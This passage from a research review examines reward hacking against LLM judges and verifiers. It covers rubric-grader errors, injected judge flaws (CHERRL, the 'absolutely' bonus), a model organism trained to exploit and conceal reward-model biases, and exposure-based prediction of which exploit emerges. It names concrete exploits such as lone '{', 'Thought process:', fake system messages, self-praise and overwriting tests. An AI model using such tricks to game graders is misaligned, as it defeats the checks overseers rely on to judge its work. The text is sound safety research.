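The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the models against medical and science experts, using a score that averages performance on met and unmet criteria. In medicine, the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The results in science were similar. By this test, the strong grader was about as accurate as the panel members, so some of its supposed errors may have been the panel's. The test used answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

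In agreement with experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B, but the difference in reward hacking was large.

### The graders' mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer only implied or didn't properly support. In the remaining 29.4%, it matched the answer to the criterion imprecisely, for example by crediting an answer that discussed the right topic but did not make the required claim.

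The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types of mistake were almost the same for both graders and changed little during training. This suggests that the stronger grader makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. However, GPT-5.4 wrote a short description of each mistake and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, which may have hidden some differences between the graders.

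All three types are easy to imagine in a hurried human evaluator. They are also much less conspicuous than invented rules and self-praise.

### The self-internalization gap

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed a measure called the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. The gap is

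average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

The result is normally negative. For example, if the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 26% less probable without the rubric. A gap closer to zero means the policy now writes more as it would if it were given the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training and then stayed level or widened, while with the strong grader it kept closing until the end. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so an experimenter could use it to decide when to stop training.

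The measure works because the policy can already write much better answers when it is given the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy's answers a score of 0.75 when the policy had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak grader raised the score without the rubric to at most 0.38.

The gap can't detect faults in the rubric, though, because it compares the policy's answers with what the policy would write to satisfy that same rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric rated the policy's answers as worse than before.

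### Good grading with an incomplete rubric

To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the trained and untrained policies. In the medical run with the strong grader, the models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. In science, the preference for the untrained policy without the rubric was weaker, though the trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

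Poor rubric design is a different problem from grader error. A grader makes an error when it credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. A rubric is badly designed if it omits something important, so that an answer can meet more of the criteria and still be worse. A stronger grader can reduce grader error, but it may follow an incomplete rubric just as faithfully as a weaker one would.

In the medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other undesirable content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and included more false claims. Judges without the rubric rated them as more complete (5.63 vs. 4.56 out of 7), but less accurate (4.00 vs. 4.85) and much less concise (2.80 vs. 5.71).

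Those judges were also given instructions, which listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Some of the preference for the untrained policy may therefore come from these instructions. But the lower accuracy ratings are hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, especially in medicine. Training a new policy with a rubric that gave more weight to errors would test whether the original rubric caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues did not run this experiment, and because of limited compute, they trained only once in each set-up.

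### Did the hacking stop, start later or go unnoticed?

If an experiment shows less hacking with a stronger judge, the judge may have removed an opportunity to hack, the policy may need more time to find a way to hack, or the experimenter's measure may have the same weakness as the judge. Each explanation needs a different check.

The runs with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader came closest to removing much of the reward hacking. The exploitation rate stayed low, and the panel's reward kept pace with the training reward. But the medical runs ended after about 475 steps, while the policies of Liu, Yu and colleagues began their rapid rise only after 700 or more. Steps aren't directly comparable between the studies because the batch sizes and rewards differ. Still, GPT-OSS-120B proved easy to fool once a policy had found the right strategy, so a longer run might have ended differently.

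Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. An experimenter who stopped early could have concluded that the 14B judge was safe. To distinguish delay from prevention, it makes sense to train until the training reward stops rising, rather than for the same number of steps with every judge.

Hacking that the reference judge misses is harder to find, because more training only makes the results look better. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how often stronger judges share a weaker judge's mistakes. A 4B Qwen3 model answered maths problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

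Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in training. A 14B model from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterwards. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% before and 55% after. A stronger judge or a mixed panel would therefore have rejected some of the wrong answers but still overestimated the policy's performance, so the reference judge needs to be chosen as carefully as the training judge.

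Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than using a larger judge. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to work out the problem again before checking the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Committing first works if the judge can solve the problem itself and the answers are easy to compare, which is often not true of essays or research plans.

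Another option is to help the judge by giving it criticism of the solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy to solve difficult maths problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without criticism, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. With criticism, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. However, the critic could also exploit the judge. In early tests, it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, so the researchers had to impose a word limit.

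### Choosing a weak judge to see an effect

An experimenter studying reward hacking may choose a weak judge because the hacking appears sooner and training costs less. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the policy hacked it faster.

There can be good reasons to use a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues wanted to represent a future in which developers use an older model to train a more capable one. Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers still use weak graders partly because strong ones are much more expensive. In both cases, the weak judge resembles one that a developer might use. But if an experimenter chose a weak judge only because stronger judges produced no effect, we can learn little from the result about developers who use stronger judges.

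A weak judge can also serve as a faster substitute for a strong one if both make the same kinds of mistakes. The error types in the rubric experiments suggest that they sometimes do. But in Wang's study, wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled a 3B Llama model, though wrong answers learned against larger Qwen judges fooled the Llama model somewhat more often. The policies that hacked non-reasoning judges likewise got low scores from gpt-oss-120b. A policy trained against a weak judge may therefore learn exploits that work only on weak judges.

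A judge that accepts obviously wrong answers can make an experiment on misleading people less sensitive, even though it produces more reward hacking. Training against it doesn't push the policy towards subtler errors, and human evaluators will reject what the policy writes. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk in their programming experiment by copying a shortcut that their evaluators used. The number of errors a judge makes matters less than whether people make the same errors and whether the policy is likely to find them, which Lyu and colleagues tried to predict before training.

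The simplest way to test whether a result depends on a weak judge is to repeat the run with a stronger one and change nothing else. If the same behaviour still appears, but later in training, the weak judge probably sped up something that could also happen in ordinary training. If it doesn't appear, the experimenter should extend the run and read a sample of the answers before concluding that the stronger judge prevented it. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the refusals by reading the answers, after the scores from gpt-oss-120b had made training look successful.

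## What is learned by building a known flaw into the judge?

If the experimenter builds a flaw into the judge, nobody has to read answers to discover what the policy exploited. The experimenter can count how often the policy exploits the flaw at every training step, and can remove the flaw for comparison. But the result is about a flaw the experimenter chose, and training may have different effects when the judge's flaws arise naturally.

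### A clean judge plus a bonus

CHERRL, the test environment from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses the reward

J_biased = J_unbiased + α·b.

J_unbiased is the score from 0 to 1 that an ordinary LLM judge gives using a rubric. A second LLM judge looks for one chosen feature in the answer and sets b to 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The constant α is the size of the bonus for having the feature, and is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with the feature and a J_unbiased of 0.4 therefore gets a total of 0.9 and beats an answer that scores 0.8 without the feature.

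The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with detailed constraints, and from the medical dataset HealthBench. On each dataset, they rewarded one of four features at a time: particular wording, a kindly tone, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. The wording was "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench.

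The researchers combined two signals to date the onset of hacking. One is the average difference between J_biased and J_unbiased, which equals α times the share of answers that earn the bonus. With α = 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers earn the bonus. The other signal is the share of high-scoring answers (a total of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern for the feature. The researchers smoothed both signals over five steps and tried three thresholds for the difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they found the earliest step at which both signals reached their thresholds, and they took the most common of these steps as the onset.

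Neither signal depends on whether J_unbiased has stopped rising, so the rule identifies when the policy starts getting the bonus regularly. This may happen before its answers get worse.

### Six settings with hacking and two without

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The table also gives each policy's score on a benchmark close to its training task (IFBench for policies trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench's own benchmark for those trained on HealthBench).

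| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range over the 12 combinations) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
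| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean judge alone raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. Every policy that hacked scored lower than the one trained with the clean judge, although two of the HealthBench policies still ended slightly above their starting point. Because only the bonus differed between the runs, the cause of the lower scores is much clearer than it would be in a comparison of two off-the-shelf judges.

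Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets, so a flaw that appears late can still be harmful. Some general benchmarks didn't reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, higher than the cleanly trained policy's 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same features as their biased judge.

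The researchers think the other two settings produced no hacking because the features are rare there. Few medical answers have a rigid three-part format, and few answers to technical instructions end with kind wishes. Lyu and colleagues saw the same effect when they built a judge that accepted every answer without the usual box around its final result. A policy they had seeded with the habit of omitting the box began to exploit the judge at step 150. An unseeded policy omitted the box in only five of 76,800 samples, in at most five of 9,600 groups, and never exploited the judge. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an answer that the policy doesn't write, so even a large flaw in the judge can stay harmless for a whole run.

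### Discoverability and exploitability

CHERRL's developers call a flaw discoverable if hacking starts early, and exploitable if the behaviour spreads quickly after that. They argue that discoverability depends on how often the feature occurs in good answers. To measure this, they took the answers from the first 60 steps and called an answer successful (T) if its clean score was above 0.5. With B for an answer that has the feature, the odds ratio is

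OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))].

If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones have the feature, for example, the odds ratio is 0.25/0.111, or 2.25. A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers, so training on quality also makes the feature more common and gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. A value below 1 means that training on quality makes the feature less common.

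*Alignment Tampering* (2026) supports the idea that a feature can spread even when the reward model gives it no bonus, if it tends to appear in better answers. Four reward models that showed no preference for the keyword "AI" still gave higher average scores to answers that contained it, because the policy's answers with the keyword were better in other ways.

CHERRL's own evidence for the link is thin, consisting of six runs whose odds ratios and onsets have a rank correlation of −0.83. With six independent points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation comes from the two self-praise runs, which have the lowest odds ratios and the latest onsets. Among the other four runs, the rank correlation is only −0.4.

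A further test with different bonuses weakens the claim. The researchers repeated two settings, format on VerInstruct and wording on HealthBench, with α at 0.3 and 1.0. They report that the feature with the lower odds ratio always took longer to discover, but their figures show the opposite at both values. At α = 0.3, format had a higher odds ratio than wording (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against 133). At α = 1.0, format again had the higher odds ratio (0.95 against 0.87) and the later onset (step 262 against 70). The order fits the claim only at the original α of 0.5, and only if the odds ratio covers the first 60 steps rather than the first 30. An obvious alternative explanation is how often the policy produces each feature before training, which the researchers themselves give as the explanation for the two settings without hacking.

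To measure exploitability, the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature on request. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for wording, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. Format was also the only feature that spread slowly once it appeared. Its share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whichever bonus the researchers used, while wording on HealthBench grew from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. It makes sense that a policy is slow to adopt a format it often gets wrong, but the evidence for this contrast comes from only one feature on one dataset.

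GRPO may explain why a larger bonus made so little difference to this speed. It rescales rewards within each group, so when all the answers in a group are equally good and only one earns the bonus, that answer gets the same advantage whether α is 0.3 or 1.0. The size of the bonus matters only when the clean scores differ, because it then determines how much quality the policy can give up for the feature. The same experiment with PPO might therefore be more sensitive to α.

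Known onsets can also be used to score methods for detecting hacking. With an organic flaw, researchers would first have to agree on when the hacking began. CHERRL gave a detection agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six runs, but not the split between clean score and bonus. The better of the agent's two versions came within 16 steps of the onset in five runs and missed it by 82 steps in the sixth, where the format spread gradually. A simpler monitor that read a few answers at fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

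### A bonus for one word

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used an even simpler flaw to test whether policies that reason before they answer are more prone to reward hacking. They took Skywork, a widely used reward model, and added half a standard deviation to its score whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". A program can detect this word without error, whereas CHERRL needs an LLM to detect its features. They also looked for signs of hacking in policies trained with the unmodified reward model.

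| Measure | Policy without reasoning | Policy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with "absolutely", step 0 | 3% | 1% |
| Answers with "absolutely", step 40 | 3% | 15% |
| Answers with "absolutely", step 70 | 19% | 96% |
| Answers with "absolutely", step 100 | 95% | 96% |
| Organic: change in length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Organic: change in bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Organic: change in answers that end by inviting another question | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
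| Organic: change in answers that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

With the fake reward, both policies ended up using the word almost every time. The policy that reasoned reached that point sooner, even though it had used the word less often at the start.

On the organic measures, the reasoning policy praised itself more but used fewer bullet points, and both policies' answers grew by about the same length. These results suggest that reasoning changes which features the policy exploits, whereas an experimenter who had run only the fake-reward test might have concluded that reasoning makes hacking worse in general. But the organic measures are harder to interpret than the fake-reward test, because a longer answer or a list may be what the user needed, and nobody knows how much Skywork rewards each feature for its own sake.

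### Flaws that the policy has read about

In CHERRL, the policy can find the flaw only by trial and error. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that first learned about the judge's flaws from documents. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic papers, memos and articles that presented these flaws as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47.

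The trained model also exploited the other five errors, which the training had never rewarded. When given a news article about a newly discovered reward-model error, it sometimes exploited that error too. It did so more often than it followed similar articles about the preferences of mathematicians or academic reviewers. Without the synthetic documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour.

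This conclusion depends on the flaws being invented. The researchers decided which five errors would earn no reward, so reward for those behaviours can't explain why they increased. With a naturally occurring flaw, an experimenter could rarely be sure that earlier training hadn't rewarded it.

Marks and colleagues wanted a model organism, a model with a deliberately induced bad trait, to test whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective, so they also trained it to conceal what it was doing. The experiment shows that a policy can generalise from some known judge errors to others. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. Because the researchers supplied examples of the exploits, it also provides little evidence of how fast a policy would find them on its own.

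Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a judge scoring new answers during training. The preferred answer in each pair exploited more of the invented errors. The resulting model also exploited the held-out errors, while a version trained only to imitate high-reward answers generalised less well.

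The central finding thus held when the model and training method changed, but a finding about auditing did not. Marks and colleagues had extracted information about the errors in 11.4% of attempts by asking the model to complete a text about "the assistant". The same technique extracted almost nothing from the Llama model after it was trained to resist questioning. Anyone can copy an injected flaw exactly, because it is a file or a formula, but details of the training can still change the result.

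### Flaws in tests and programs

Researchers also plant flaws in coding environments. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) lists CATCH, ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and Countdown-Code among environments "where hacking is known by construction". In such environments, the experimenter doesn't have to decide case by case whether an output counts as hacking.

CHERRL's measure of quality is uncertain because its clean score comes from an LLM. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward can be calculated exactly. A small program allows or blocks a request based on ten properties, such as the user's role, and the policy must explain the decision by naming the properties responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could calculate which properties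 mattered in each case. They then degraded this exact reward in seven ways.

One degraded version checked only whether the named properties were enough to settle the decision, so superfluous ones were not penalised. The policy learned to name seven or eight properties, in one case when three would have been enough. Its proxy reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. Another version rewarded only the correct decision and ignored the explanation. Almost every answer received the full reward, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

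When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, software and settings, the version that allowed padding did harm in all ten runs, and the harm exceeded two standard errors in seven, but the amount of harm did not replicate. This suggests that injecting a flaw can show what kind of damage to expect, but not how much. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that hand-written errors could delay learning, halt it or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate was a poor guide to which would happen.

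### The clean judge's own flaws

CHERRL calls its clean score unbiased only in the sense that it contains no added bonus. To check the score, two of its developers graded answers from 24 evaluation steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The agreement is close, but a human who follows an incomplete rubric will share its faults, and an average difference doesn't show whether the judge consistently scores too high or too low.

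These errors don't affect the measured gap between the proxy and the clean score, because the proxy includes the same clean score, which cancels out in the subtraction. They do affect claims about quality, because if the policy exploits an organic flaw in the clean judge, both scores rise and CHERRL records an improvement. The external benchmarks can help detect such false improvements. The policy trained on VerInstruct with the clean judge alone improved on IFBench but fell from 10.3 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard. A flawed judge could explain that drop, but so could narrow training.

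### Do the results carry over to organic flaws?

The basic finding, that a policy can learn a superficial feature because the judge rewards it, carries over to unmodified judges. One of the flaws CHERRL injects is a preference for self-praise, and self-praise also increased when Bhaskar and colleagues trained with an unmodified reward model. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b contained self-praise too.

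An injected flaw can't show how common such flaws are, because the experimenter put it there. Measuring that takes an audit of real judges, and the result can depend on which model attacks them. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and had language models try to write patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 successful solutions from data used to train a coding agent, and a model-based review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One treated the exact path that the test checked as a special case, much like the exploits that researchers plant on purpose.

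An injected flaw also doesn't show how easily a policy finds a real one. The best evidence on this is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a preregistered study of the errors in an existing set of programming tests. The original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained one group of policies on them and another on about 105 extra tests per task. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks.

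The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow over 400 training steps in any of three model families, nor in an extension to 800 steps. In most cases that Zhang checked, the rewarded mistakes were ones the untrained models already made. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger policies or longer runs might behave differently.

Two differences between the flaws could explain why CHERRL's policies learned to hack and Zhang's did not. CHERRL's bonus makes an answer with the feature score higher than an equally good answer without it. A weak test only gives a wrong program the same reward as a right one, so training on a group that contains both does not favour the wrong one. CHERRL's bonus also applies to every prompt, so a habit reinforced on one prompt is rewarded on the others too, whereas a gap in one task's tests rewards a mistake specific to that task.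 Results from CHERRL should therefore carry over better to a judge's general preferences, such as favouring self-praise, than to scattered failures to notice errors.

The size of the bonus also matters. An organic preference may be much weaker than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowering α to 0.3 delayed hacking on HealthBench from step 91 to step 133. An experimenter could choose a realistic value by first measuring a real judge's preference. *Alignment Tampering* used a test that would suit this purpose. GPT-4.1-mini wrote pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the keyword "AI". One reward model designed to resist reward hacking scored the answer with the keyword higher in 96.8% of pairs. The average score difference within such pairs would give an estimate of α for that feature.

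Even a realistic α would not capture how flaws combine. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* notes that real verifiers may have several failure modes that interact and depend on the prompt. For instance, a judge might reward length and confidence separately, and reward them even more when they occur together. CHERRL's formula could include several bonuses, but its developers have so far tested only one at a time. Testing two flaws separately and then together would show whether a policy exploits the pair sooner than either one alone, and the experimenter would still know exactly what each bonus contributed.

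## Can the flaw that training will exploit be predicted from the judge?

Predicting the flaw requires knowing the policy as well as the judge, because a flaw matters only if the policy sometimes writes the answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by combining how often it writes each kind of bad answer with how often the judge accepts that kind. They were right in 21 of the 22 runs where the policy exploited any flaw. But they first had to train the policy to write bad answers, which made the experiment less realistic.

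### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with known answers. A program first compared each answer with the reference answer. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 14% of right ones, for example when the policy writes 45° and the reference answer is π/4. A language model therefore rechecked every answer the program had rejected.

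One of these language models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and another was a version of it that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Among the answers the program had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49% for the original model. The share of its acceptances that were correct was also higher, at 73% compared with 68%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned that the fine-tuned verifier would accept a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. The reward rose sharply, while correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, eventually fell steeply. The policy trained with the original model did not learn to exploit it.

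Testing the two verifiers on known tricks does not explain the difference. The original model accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols such as "{" and 21% of gibberish answers, compared with 30% and 11% for the fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues suggest their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original model's flaws.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed a similar problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently accepted. The team then tested ten trivial strings on a range of judges. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did (0.88 against 0.80, out of 1), but it accepted the trivial strings 67% of the time on average, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted them 13% of the time. As with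 reasoning judges, agreement scores did not predict how a judge would handle unusual answers.

A judge's false-positive rate also depends on its prompt. When Zhao and colleagues removed the maths question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of trivial strings on one benchmark dropped from 79% to 3%. Huang and colleagues included the question in the fine-tuned verifier's prompt but not in the original model's, which also had an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. Some of the difference between the two verifiers may therefore come from their prompts rather than from fine-tuning. An experimenter should measure a judge's false-positive rate with the exact prompt that training will use.

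### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues looked for the missing part of the explanation in the policy. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it should earn per step at the start of training:

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate,

where N is the number of responses per step, 256 in their experiments. Propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate is the judge's rate for that pattern alone.

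Suppose the policy answers with a lone "{" 4% of the time, or about ten times per step. The fine-tuned verifier accepts "{" on 63% of problems, so the pattern earns about 6.5 rewards per step. The original model accepts it on 13%, which gives about 1.3. In the main experiments, no policy exploited a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92.

Only one policy exploited the original model, and Lyu and colleagues had trained that policy to produce "Thought process:" with a propensity of about 4%. The original model accepts this pattern on 37% of problems, so at that propensity the pattern has an exposure of about 3.8. This is a plausible solution to the puzzle, but nobody measured how often the policy in the original experiment wrote these patterns.

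Unlike CHERRL's discoverability, which researchers can measure only once hacking has begun, exposure can be calculated before training.

### The 36 main runs

Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns include empty symbols, fake system messages and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The team measured how often each of seven judges accepted a typical example of each pattern on 471 maths problems.

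They then varied the policy's propensity by seeding, which meant fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with examples of the 14 patterns. They randomly divided the patterns into three groups and made three starting policies, so that each pattern appeared at each dose in exactly one policy.

| Starting policy | Each pattern in group A | Each pattern in group B | Each pattern in group C |
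|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% of examples | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Because the doses did not depend on the judges, a pattern that a judge often accepts could be rare in one policy and common in another. The researchers measured each policy's actual propensities by sampling 4,000 answers on the hard problems and 4,000 on the easy ones.

Twenty-four runs trained each of the three policies against four of the judges, on hard and easy problems separately. Another nine runs used the other three judges on hard problems only, to test whether the results carried over. The last three runs were controls without seeding. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong in that way and accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

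In 12 runs, the policy exploited at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, that pattern ranked first on neither factor.

Auditing the judge can still help narrow down which flaws training might exploit. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exploited patterns had a higher false-positive rate than unexploited ones in 93.7% of comparisons, and a higher exposure in 97.4%. Assuming that less accurate judges are riskier gave the right order only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

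The 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs share only three starting policies. They also cover few patterns, since just four patterns accounted for every case of exploitation with the first four judges.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. By that point, the first pattern to be exploited had typically earned a few hundred rewards (234 to 804), so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time needed. Lyu and colleagues fitted the formula log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x, where t is the training step, x is the exposure and the logarithms are natural. With an exposure of 6.5, exploitation should begin around step 41.

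### Why hard prompts matter

No policy exploited anything on the easy problems, even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4. The reason lies in how GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted about 64% on easy problems, which gives 0.7. An accepted "{" therefore has well over twice as much influence on a hard problem as on an easy one, because fewer other answers earn a reward.

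Each rejected answer gets an advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), so a pattern's average advantage over acceptances and rejections is proportional to its false-positive rate minus q. Training therefore favours a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. If the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, the average advantage is about 1.0 when q is 20% but almost zero when q is 64%. If the judge accepts "{" only 13% of the time, training discourages it even on hard problems.

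Lyu and colleagues also tried multiplying propensity by this average advantage. The resulting score identified the same 12 patterns and separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mainly because harmless patterns on easy problems scored lower.

The hard and easy problems came partly from different datasets, so difficulty was not the only difference between them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it kept the problems the same. Wu and Tang let two small policies overwrite the tests that graded their code, and limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both policies turn to overwriting the tests sooner.

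### Masking, rarer patterns and failed predictions

Lyu and colleagues ran two further tests, recording their predictions before training. In four runs, they masked one pattern by having a program reject it, as a developer might do to fix a known flaw. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. Masking the pattern that a policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy soon began exploiting another flaw.

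In the run where exposure gave the wrong prediction, a fake system message had the highest exposure, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the fake message had little advantage and did not spread. The policy instead exploited a pattern with the third-highest exposure. The score based on average advantage was also wrong, ranking this pattern second.

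In the other test, Lyu and colleagues seeded much less, using only two patterns at a time, which made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with either propensity or the false-positive rate. The table gives one of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Exploited first (propensity, false-positive rate) | Exposure | Other seeded pattern (propensity, false-positive rate) | Exposure |
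|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (2.1%, 61%) | 3.3 | Unsupported claim to be correct (0.6%, 90%) | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.5%, 69%) | 4.3 | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%) | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported claim to be correct (1.4%, 90%) | 3.2 | Fake system message (1.9%, 30%) | 1.4 |

Exposure correctly predicted which flaw training would exploit in all six runs. These were fairly clear cases, though, because the researchers trained a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest. They abandoned another pair because the two scores did not disagree reliably enough.

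Exposure predicts only the first flaw that a policy exploits. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Once most answers are a lone "{", the judge accepts about 69% of them, so only a pattern it accepts more often can become more common. "Thought process:", which it accepts 86% of the time, can spread if the policy still produces it occasionally. An experimenter who looks only at the final policy may find a different exploit from the one that appeared first.

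There was also a false alarm in one run with the judge General-Verifier, where a pattern had an exposure of 2.74 but the policy did not exploit anything.

### What seeding costs in realism

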